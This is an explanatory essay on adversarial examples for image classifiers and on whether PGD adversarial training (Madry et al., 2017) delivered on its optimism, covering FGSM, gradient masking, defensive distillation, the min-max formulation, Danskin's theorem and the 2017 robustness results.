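# Did PGD Adversarial Training Solve Adversarial Examples? The Optimism of 2017–2019 and Its Record

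## What were adversarial examples, and why had defences failed by early 2017?

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known ones are photographs in which a change too faint for a person to see turns a neural network's answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The main remedy is adversarial training, which means generating such inputs while the network is learning and teaching it to label them correctly. In June 2017 five MIT researchers proposed a more demanding form of it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They trained networks against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps, and concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach". Earlier defences had also looked promising at first, but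 by that spring better attacks had broken most of them, and the way those defences failed explains much of what the MIT group set out to do.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier maps pixels to labels. A 32×32 colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It combines them with its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers, to produce one score per class. Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The loss, which measures the network's error, is close to zero when the correct label gets a high probability and grows as that probability falls.

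The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Training uses it to move the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which way to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Most of the attacks below use this method.

### The discovery

The timeline of attacks on learning systems in Goodfellow (2017), *Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, starts with a 2004 paper on evading spam filters and reaches neural networks with work by Biggio and colleagues in 2013. Later that year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed how small a change to an image could fool a network. They searched for the smallest change that would make the network give the image a chosen wrong label. The exact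 problem is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. This method found a change that worked for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, a typical change of about 0.0065 per pixel value made AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, answer "ostrich" each time.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time under noise strong enough to make the images hardly readable, while adversarial changes roughly sixteen times weaker reduced its accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues made them for each of six digit classifiers and tested them on the other five, where they caused error rates from 2% to 87%.

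The term "adversarial example" has never had one agreed meaning. Goodfellow (2018), who says he coined it while helping to write the 2013 paper, prefers a definition based on the attacker's intent that does not require the change to be small. Most experiments do require a small change, because that is the easiest way to be sure the right answer hasn't changed.

### What an attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what an attacker knows and may change. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed. Its meaning depends on the norm used to measure the change. Four norms recur in this literature, and the table shows the size of two changes to a 32×32 colour image under each.

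| Norm | What it measures | Every value shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | the Euclidean length of the change | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | the sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 | the number of pixels changed | 1,024 | 1 |

The two alterations are almost the same size in L2 but differ greatly by the other three measures. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used L0, L2 and L∞ in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* because earlier work had, and conceded that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

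Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has only partial information, and often trains a substitute model, attacks that, and relies on the resulting adversarial examples also fooling the target. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested defences against an attacker unaware of the defence, one who knew the method but not its parameters, and one who knew everything.

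Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound, since a stronger attack can lower it. Carlini and Wagner pointed out in 2016 that proving a lower bound was much harder and had so far always required approximations.

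### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation. Some models compute a score by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε raises the score most by adding ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every value with a negative weight. These small effects add up, so the score rises by ε times the average absolute weight times the number of values.

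For 3,072 values, an average absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the worst-case shift in the score is about 0.96. If the score is the log-odds of "cat" against "dog", this shift lowers the probability of "cat" from 72% to about 50%. If the weights are equal in size and the changes have random signs, the effects mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017, which is why noise is so much weaker than an attack. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, so with the same weights it would be nearly 3.9 for a 64×64 colour image.

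A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the weights and L the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in that direction. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

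The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still called it "currently generally accepted" while proposing a different account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then mapped the linear pieces that make up a network's function and found that the path from an image to its FGSM version crosses many of them, more than a path in a random direction does. The network is therefore not linear over that distance. FGSM can still succeed because it only needs the signs of the gradient to be a fair guide to which way to change each pixel.

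### Training on FGSM examples, and gradient masking

FGSM made adversarial training practical because it took little compute. Goodfellow and colleagues used a loss that counted each clean image and its FGSM version equally, and they recomputed the FGSM version as the model's weights changed. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes the image towards the class the network considers least likely. When this attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, an undefended network classified 27.2% of the attacked images correctly and the trained one 74.5%, close to its 77.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Against an attack that took ten steps of 1/255, the trained network's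 accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the undefended network. Under a different multi-step attack, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one, at 23.5% against 26.4%. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but found that it took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Multi-step examples transferred poorly between models, so Kurakin and colleagues expected their hardened network to hold up against at least black-box attackers. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, May 2017) showed that it did not. At a budget of 16/256, the white-box one-step attack caused 26.6% error on the hardened network, while examples made on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. A working defence should not be more vulnerable to an attacker who knows less about the network.

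In their explanation, one-step training searches for weights that give a low loss at the point FGSM finds. A network can achieve this by classifying correctly everywhere within the budget, or by bending the loss surface sharply around each image so that the gradient measured there points in a harmless direction. Nothing in the procedure favours the first solution, and the hardened network had learned the second. The average cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for an ordinary network and 0.02 for the hardened one (1 would mean the same direction). One-step examples made on the hardened network were weaker even against undefended models.

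This is gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients become useless to attackers but the adversarial examples remain. Tramèr and colleagues exposed it by taking a random step of half the budget, to get away from the bent region, before following the gradient. Error on the hardened network rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random direction worked better than the network's own gradient for the first step.

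The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) illustrates it with a classifier that reports only its top label and hides the probabilities. A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. But every image that fooled the classifier before still fools it, and an attacker can find such images by training a substitute model, attacking that, and using the resulting examples on the original. Goodfellow and Papernot thought that adversarial training had flattened the model and removed its gradient. The measurements of Tramèr and colleagues fit this explanation only in part, because the adversarially trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10 on average) and pointed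 in the wrong direction for an attack.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network in training cannot distort. On one architecture, this cut the highest error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with the random first step, were about as effective as before.

### Defensive distillation

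The other leading defence of the period failed in a similar way. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained a network with its scores divided by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. They then trained a second network at the same temperature, using the first one's probabilities instead of hard labels, and stopped dividing the scores once training was done. They reported that an attack's success rate fell from 95% to under 0.5%, and that the gradients attackers rely on shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method also resisted FGSM.

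Defensive distillation appeared to work only because it shrank the gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained that a network trained at temperature 100 learns scores about 100 times larger to compensate. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Once the temperature is removed, scores that large push the softmax to almost exactly 0 or 1, where its slope vanishes. They also disrupt the original attack, which used the raw scores. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation.

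Defensive distillation stopped the attacks that existed when its inventors tested it, as they reported, but they did not test it against an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

### Ten detectors

Some researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, dated 1 May 2017, Krakovna (2017) cited two such methods as encouraging signs: a detector network attached to the classifier and a statistical test on image components. She thought attacks were still ahead but that "the defense side is starting to catch up".

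Carlini and Wagner's detection paper appeared the same month. It tested ten methods from seven papers, including detectors of both kinds, and defeated all of them. Under an attack tailored to each, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One design trained the network to put adversarial examples in an extra class. On MNIST this caught 98.5% of strong examples made for the unprotected network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the protected network itself, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the detector had to reject 40% of the genuine images to catch 70% of the attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of it.

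### The field in spring 2017

Goodfellow and Papernot compared this to "whack-a-mole", since each defence closed some holes and left others open. In OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), they and four colleagues went further, reporting that every strategy they had tested failed against an attacker who knew about the defence. The two posts share much of their text, so they count as one opinion, though from people well placed to judge.

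Some researchers suspected that neural networks were inherently vulnerable to adversarial examples, but nobody had shown it. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued in 2014 that the linear behaviour that makes networks easy to train also makes them easy to fool. The same paper gave the main reason for hope. A large enough network can represent a function that resists small perturbations, which a shallow linear model cannot, so the open question was whether training would find one. In February 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot left the matter undecided, noting that theorists had no good tools for describing the solutions to the attacker's optimisation problem and so could not argue that a defence ruled out any set of adversarial examples.

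On 14 June Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, traced the limits of existing defences to the lack of verification, meaning that researchers tested models under some conditions and proved nothing about the rest. Mądry and colleagues made a similar complaint that month. They wrote that recent findings suggested that adversarial attacks "may be an inherent weakness of deep learning models". But it was unclear what the published defences guaranteed. Nobody could be sure that an attack had found the worst example or that a defence had ruled out any well-defined class of them.

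## How does PGD adversarial training work, and what does it guarantee?

Earlier defences were mostly designed to stop a known attack. Mądry and colleagues first defined what a classifier must achieve to be robust against every attack in a stated class, then looked for a training method that came close to achieving it.

### The min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that keep the loss L small on average, over images x and labels y from some distribution D. Such an average is almost blind to adversarial examples. Mądry and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides, compared adversarial noise to "a needle in a haystack": a network can do well on nearly every image it meets while a bad input lies right next to each of them. The remedy is to change the quantity that training minimises. Let S be the set of perturbations δ that the threat model allows, for example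 every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε. The new objective is

minimise over θ: E [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E stands for the average over D.

The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and searches S for the perturbation of a given image that produces the highest loss, as a white-box attacker would. The outer minimisation trains the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average. As the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains, the attacker moves second and already knows the weights, so a defence gains nothing in this formulation by relying on the attacker's ignorance.

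Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this kind back through robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst values of uncertain data, to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 paper on decision functions that minimise the maximum risk. Huang and colleagues, in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham and colleagues, in work on robust optimisation, had already applied the idea to neural networks in 2015. According to Mądry and colleagues, both groups thought the inner maximisation could be hard to solve, so they replaced the loss with a linear approximation and trained against one-step attacks.

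Shaham and colleagues also tested their networks only against FGSM, and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure can't reflect real robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell the images apart.

FGSM training also addresses the min-max problem, but it solves the inner maximization crudely, because FGSM finds the worst L∞ perturbation only if the loss is linear within the budget.

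### The attack

PGD is a better way of solving the inner half. For an L∞ budget the update is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π_{x+S} ( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns a point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. The attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point, and keep only its signs.
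3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its sign.
4. Pull back to the limit any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) points out that "descent" is the wrong word, since the attack increases the loss. Kurakin and colleagues had already used several small FGSM steps. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that without the random start, a network can learn a loss surface that is shallow exactly at the training images and steep just beside them. The same bending had undermined one-step training.

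A two-pixel image can illustrate the projection step. Suppose the original values are 100 and 200 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, so the first value can range from 92 to 108 and the second from 192 to 208. Suppose also that the loss near this image is 1 + 0.05a + 0.02b + 0.01b², where a and b are the changes from the original values. The random start is (105, 197), and each step has size 2.

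| Step | Signs of the gradient | Before projection | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | (105, 197) | 1.28 |
| 1 | +, − | (107, 195) | (107, 195) | 1.50 |
| 2 | +, − | (109, 193) | (108, 193) | 1.75 |
| 3 | +, − | (110, 191) | (108, 192) | 1.88 |
| 4 to 7 | +, − | (110, 190) | (108, 192) | 1.88 |

From the third step on, the attack stays in a corner of the allowed square because the projection undoes every further move. This corner is a local maximum, but the loss is higher elsewhere in the square. A run that starts at (94, 204) moves towards the opposite edge in the second value and reaches (108, 208) on the seventh step, where the loss is 2.20. Any start with a second value below 199 ends on the side with the lower loss. An attacker who restarts from several random points and keeps the highest loss will probably find the better corner, but a single run doesn't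 show that a better one exists.

For an L2 budget, Mądry and colleagues stepped along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of along its signs. The allowed region is a ball, and if a change falls outside it, the projection shrinks the whole change until its Euclidean length is within the budget.

### The training loop

PGD training puts this attack inside ordinary network training:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
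2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights, from a new random start.
3. Replace each image with the perturbed version and keep its label.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed images with respect to the weights, treating the perturbations as fixed.
5. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.
6. Repeat with the next batch until training ends.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, for pixel values between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. They ran PGD once per image in each pass through the data, because the next pass would use a different starting point. The extra gradient computations, 40 per weight update on MNIST and 7 on CIFAR-10, make training slow.

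Unlike Goodfellow and colleagues, the MIT group trained only on perturbed images, as the formula requires. Mixing in some clean images remained common because it tends to slightly improve accuracy on unperturbed images.

### Danskin's theorem

Step 4 of the loop looks suspect because it computes the gradient as if the perturbation were a fixed part of the image, even though the worst perturbation may change when the weights do.

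Danskin's theorem, a result from 1966, gives conditions under which this is correct. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) on one image, and φ(θ) for its maximum over S. Suppose that S is compact (for a region of pixel space, closed and bounded), that g is continuous and differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously, and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

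∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. For example, if an attacker has only two options, with losses of 2.0 and 1.5, a small enough change in the weights can't lift the second loss above the first. Close to the current weights, the worst-case loss is just the loss on the first option, so the two have the same gradient. A small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss, so the step is in a descent direction.

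Real networks violate all three of the conditions that matter, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledged two of the violations. Common network components such as ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, put kinks in the loss, so it isn't differentiable everywhere. The group argued that the kinks occupy a set of measure zero, so training practically never lands on one. PGD also doesn't find the true maximum. As a partial fix, the group noted that if PGD stops at a local maximum, the theorem applies to a smaller region in which that point is the highest. The weight update then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, though possibly not at the worse ones it missed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example in which a suboptimal perturbation produces a gradient of zero and training stops.

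The third breach went unnoticed for longer. The theorem needs a single worst perturbation, but the paper's appendix derived a corollary without that condition, claiming that the negative gradient at any maximiser is a descent direction as long as it isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches a one-line version. The "network" has one weight θ, and the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1 to maximise θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. At δ = 1 the gradient with respect to θ is 1, so according to the corollary, lowering θ should reduce the worst-case loss. But θ = 0 is already the minimum of |θ|, so moving in either direction raises it.

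The proof shows that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and wrongly concludes that it must fall in the opposite direction. That inference holds for smooth functions but fails at the tip of a V, where the function rises on both sides. Under the correct theorem, when several perturbations tie for worst, the slope of the worst-case loss in a given direction is the largest of their slopes in that direction. A direction therefore lowers the worst-case loss only if it lowers the loss on every tied perturbation. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the practical version of this problem, in which an update that makes the model less sensitive to one adversarial example may make it more sensitive to another for the same image.

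The broken corollary seems to have done little harm in practice. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several perturbations to find a true descent direction. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training and was more stable than PGD training. But PGD training still did better with the usual combination of ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a network's internal signals), and the researchers said that current theory couldn't explain why. Cevher concedes in his slides that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter". *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) had already made much the same point about the inexact inner solution, that the theorem doesn't strictly apply but training still gives good robustness, at least to the kind of perturbation used in training.

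Adversarial training has no general guarantee of convergence either. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) modeled it as a game in which attacker and defender take turns playing their best response to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own) and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust. Danskin's theorem therefore motivates the training loop, but the evidence that it works is experimental. In the MIT group's experiments, the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training on both datasets.

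### Is the attacker's problem tractable?

All of this depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum, and there was little reason to expect that it would. The loss in the two-pixel example had two peaks of different heights. The loss around a real image depends on hundreds or thousands of values and could have a huge number of peaks, a few of them far higher than the rest.

Mądry and colleagues tested this on five images from the MNIST test set and five from the CIFAR-10 test set. For both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the allowed region around each image and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the region, and the directions to them from the image were nearly perpendicular to one another. But for any one image and network, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers.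 Between two end points, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point. The losses on PGD-trained networks were also far lower than those on ordinary ones, and they levelled off after a modest number of steps.

This was the paper's most surprising finding and the basis for its optimism. If almost every run reaches about the same loss, a single run is a reasonable approximation of the worst case, and training on its output comes close to solving the min-max problem. The group compared the finding to the folklore belief that networks are trainable because the many local minima of the training loss have similar values.

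The evidence was narrow, though. It covered ten images, two datasets and one method of maximizing the loss, and it measured how consistent that method's results were, not how close they came to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues wrote that isolated maxima with much larger values might still exist, but that gradient methods had trouble finding them. A loss that rises smoothly during an attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, ran 20-step PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, much as in 2017, but the average loss curves looked similar for PGD-trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

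### The first-order conjecture

A first-order attack uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustering that no such attack would find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If that is right, a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack, including ones not yet invented. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

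They compared this to cryptography, which defines security against any attacker limited to a polynomial amount of computation, but they limited the information an attacker uses instead. They justified this limit by noting that nearly all optimisation in the field relies on gradients, and concluded that robustness to PGD would cover "all current approaches". They expected stronger protection against attackers without access to the weights, who have less information still.

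The conjecture makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that PGD does about as well as any gradient method can. The restarts support this only indirectly, because all 100,000 runs used the same loss and step rule, and changing either might produce a stronger attack. The second is that attacks without gradients pose no extra threat. This fails if a network's gradients are misleading. The 2019 version of the paper reports such a case on MNIST, where an attack that ignored gradients beat PGD when the budget was measured in L2. Researchers have since tested both claims at length.

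### Why larger networks?

Even a perfect solution of the min-max problem is useless if the smallest achievable worst-case loss is large. Mądry and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane that a straight line separates. When each point is surrounded by a square representing the attacker's budget, the line cuts through some of the squares. A boundary that avoids every square has to bend, and a network needs more capacity to represent it.

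The MNIST experiments started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size, up to sixteen times the original. The smallest networks could learn the digits with ordinary training, but with PGD training they assigned every image to the same class. The loss on PGD examples fell as the networks grew.

The results for CIFAR-10 are less clear-cut. Making the standard network ten times wider cut the loss on the PGD examples used in training from 1.11 to 0.0218, an almost perfect fit, and raised clean accuracy on test images from 79.4% to 87.3%. But robust accuracy on test images under 20-step PGD rose only from 43.7% to 45.8%. In later slides, Mądry and Kolter showed the same gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, and reported that the usual remedies for overfitting didn't seem to help.

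A network can fail to train even when it has enough capacity. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* gave training images completely random labels and found that deep networks could still memorise their adversarial versions, though some adversarial training methods failed to converge. Still, the capacity finding helped to explain why Kurakin and colleagues had seen no benefit from multi-step training on ImageNet. The MIT group found that multi-step training did work on smaller datasets with large enough networks.

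### Two different guarantees

The formula guarantees that if the true maximum of the cross-entropy loss over S is below ln 2, about 0.69, for some image, no allowed perturbation of that image can fool the network, whatever method the attacker uses. Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, so a loss below ln 2 means that probability is above one half and the answer is right. If the true worst-case loss averages 0.07 over a set of images, at most about 10% of them can have an adversarial example within the budget, because each of those has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69.

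PGD training doesn't provide this guarantee because it doesn't compute the true maximum loss. The highest loss PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, so another attack might succeed even when the loss under PGD is small. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes two alternatives. Exact combinatorial methods find the true maximum but are far too slow to run inside a training loop. Convex relaxations replace the network with a simpler problem that can only overstate the attacker's success, so they give an upper bound and therefore a proof. The chapter nevertheless found that training on the lower bound produced stronger models in practice, both on clean images and under the best attacks available.

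A high loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, pointed out that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error. A defender can reduce the error by pushing that bound down, but an attacker can raise the bound without causing an error. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can reach two points. At the first, the correct class gets 11%, another gets 9% and the rest get 10% each. At the second, the correct class gets 49% and one other class gets 51%. The loss is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so even an attacker who maximises cross-entropy perfectly would choose the first, where the network is still right, and miss the adversarial example at the second.

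Robey and colleagues proposed that the attacker should instead maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the correct one. This makes a modest difference for PGD-trained networks. In Cevher's slides, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 46.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 43.6% under the margin attack.

The guarantee also covers only the images for which the loss is small. The wide CIFAR-10 network reached a training loss of 0.0218. If that had been its true worst-case loss on new images, at most about 3% of them could have had an adversarial example. But the network misclassified 54% of the test images under a 20-step PGD attack.

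### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with FGSM, with PGD at several strengths, with PGD on Carlini and Wagner's loss (which compares the scores of the correct and incorrect classes directly), and with adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Each figure below is the share of test images that the PGD-trained network classified correctly.

| Test | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
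|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with the same number of steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| Strongest PGD, white-box | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Best transferred attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |

Without adversarial training, 20-step PGD cut the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.2% to 3.5%. Training on FGSM examples gave 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD, so the robustness to PGD came from using the multi-step attack during training.

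White-box attacks also did much more damage than transferred examples, which was encouraging because this should happen when the gradients reliably guide the attacker. Tramèr and colleagues had exposed gradient masking partly by finding the reverse. Examples made on an ordinarily trained network barely affected the CIFAR-10 model, which still classified about 86% of them correctly.

In the MNIST column, however, going from one run of 40 steps to 20 restarts of 100 steps raised the error from 6.8% to 10.7%. The final losses may cluster, but a small difference in loss determines whether the model misclassifies an image near the decision boundary.

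The success on MNIST was also peculiar. A change of 0.3 is more than nine times the CIFAR-10 budget, and a network can withstand it because the digits are mostly pure black and white. Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained network and found that it used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. In effect, the layer had learned to rescale the image and set every pixel below a threshold to zero, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When the group built similar features into networks by hand and skipped the adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled those networks on every test image.

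No such trick was available for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", and expected that larger networks and more work in the same direction would improve it.

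## What was predicted between 2017 and 2019, and by whom?

Mądry and colleagues wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach" and, in the same paper, called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Both phrases stayed in every version from 2017 to 2019. They don't contradict each other, but how strong a prediction they amount to depends on what the group meant by "secure" and how firmly they made the point elsewhere.

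### The 2017 paper

The "within reach" claim comes near the end of the introduction, where the group wrote that their findings "suggest" it. They were more careful in the conclusion, writing that the results "give us hope" that robust deep learning models "may be within current reach". Elsewhere they were bolder, taking the clustering of PGD's final losses as good evidence that a network "can be immunized against adversarial examples" and writing that their ideas about first-order attacks "chart the way towards machine learning models with guaranteed robustness".

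Their firmest forecast was about CIFAR-10. They already considered their MNIST networks "very robust". Their CIFAR-10 networks were not yet at that level, but they believed further work in the same direction "will lead to adversarially robust networks for this dataset". They set no date and didn't say what accuracy would count as robust.

They did say how to get there, by training a large enough network against the strongest possible attack. In the 2018 version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Mądry and colleagues added that their MNIST and wide CIFAR-10 networks had reached 100% accuracy on attacked training images. They concluded that optimisation was not a significant barrier. The remaining difficulty was doing equally well on new images.

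The group used "secure" in a narrower sense than most readers would. The 2017 abstract describes a guarantee that "would protect against any adversary", but the min-max formula covers only attackers who stay inside the allowed set S. For the CIFAR-10 network, that means attackers who change no pixel value by more than 8/255. Someone who read only the abstract could easily miss this limit.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this limit in the body of the paper. They wanted S to capture which images look alike to people, used the L∞ budget as a natural version of that, and called better measures of similarity an important direction for future research. They described robustness to a well-defined class of attackers as a "stepping stone" towards "fully resistant" models.

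### How the wording changed

The table compares the early text with the two later versions.

| | June 2017 | ICLR 2018 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the guarantee in the abstract covers | "any adversary" | "a well-defined class of adversaries" | "any adversary" |
| "Secure neural networks are within reach" | in the introduction | in the introduction | in the introduction |
| End of the paper's own abstract | "stepping stone" | "stepping stone" | "stepping stone" |
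| How to improve on CIFAR-10 | same direction, larger networks | understand adversarial training and find techniques to complement it | same direction, larger networks |
| Capacity that robustness requires | "significantly larger" | "significantly larger" | "larger" |
| PGD as the training attack | "optimal" | "optimal" | "reliable" |
| What the MNIST networks resist | "powerful adversaries" | "powerful adversaries" | powerful L∞ attackers |

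The abstract posted online with the first version ended more boldly than the one in the paper itself, with the hope that resistant models were "within our reach after all". The group held both views throughout, although the change from "within reach" in the online abstract to "stepping stone" in the 2019 abstract looks like a retreat. The abstract inside the 2017 paper already had the stepping-stone sentence, and the 2019 introduction still had the sentence about secure networks.

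Mądry and colleagues stated the guarantee most precisely in the ICLR abstract, where they limited it to a well-defined class of attackers. Their wording became less careful in 2019, when they went back to "any adversary" and removed the question marks from two headings, which had read "Towards Universally Robust Networks?" and "Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models?" in 2017.

The clearest change in substance followed new evidence about L2 robustness. In the ICLR version, Mądry and colleagues claimed that their MNIST network, trained only against L∞ attacks, also had good accuracy under L2 changes as large as 4.5, the size of turning about 20 black pixels fully white. They noted that some of the altered digits could confuse a human. By 2019 other researchers had found that PGD overestimated the network's L2 robustness. Mądry and colleagues then agreed that the network was unlikely to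 be that robust, suggested that its thresholding filters hid the gradient from PGD, and narrowed their conclusion about MNIST to L∞ attackers. They did not change their forecast for CIFAR-10.

### The public challenge

Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, to support their "within reach" claim and perhaps to discover new attacks.

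By the time of the ICLR version, they had received about fifteen entries for MNIST. The best one reduced the network's accuracy to roughly 93%, about two points lower than the strongest transferred attack in the paper had. No entry for CIFAR-10 improved on the group's own transferred attack, which left 64% accuracy. They contrasted this with other defences, which attackers had often broken quickly. They also cited work by Carlini, Katz and colleagues on provably minimal adversarial examples, which they summarised as showing that PGD training "reliably increased the robustness" to any L∞ attack.

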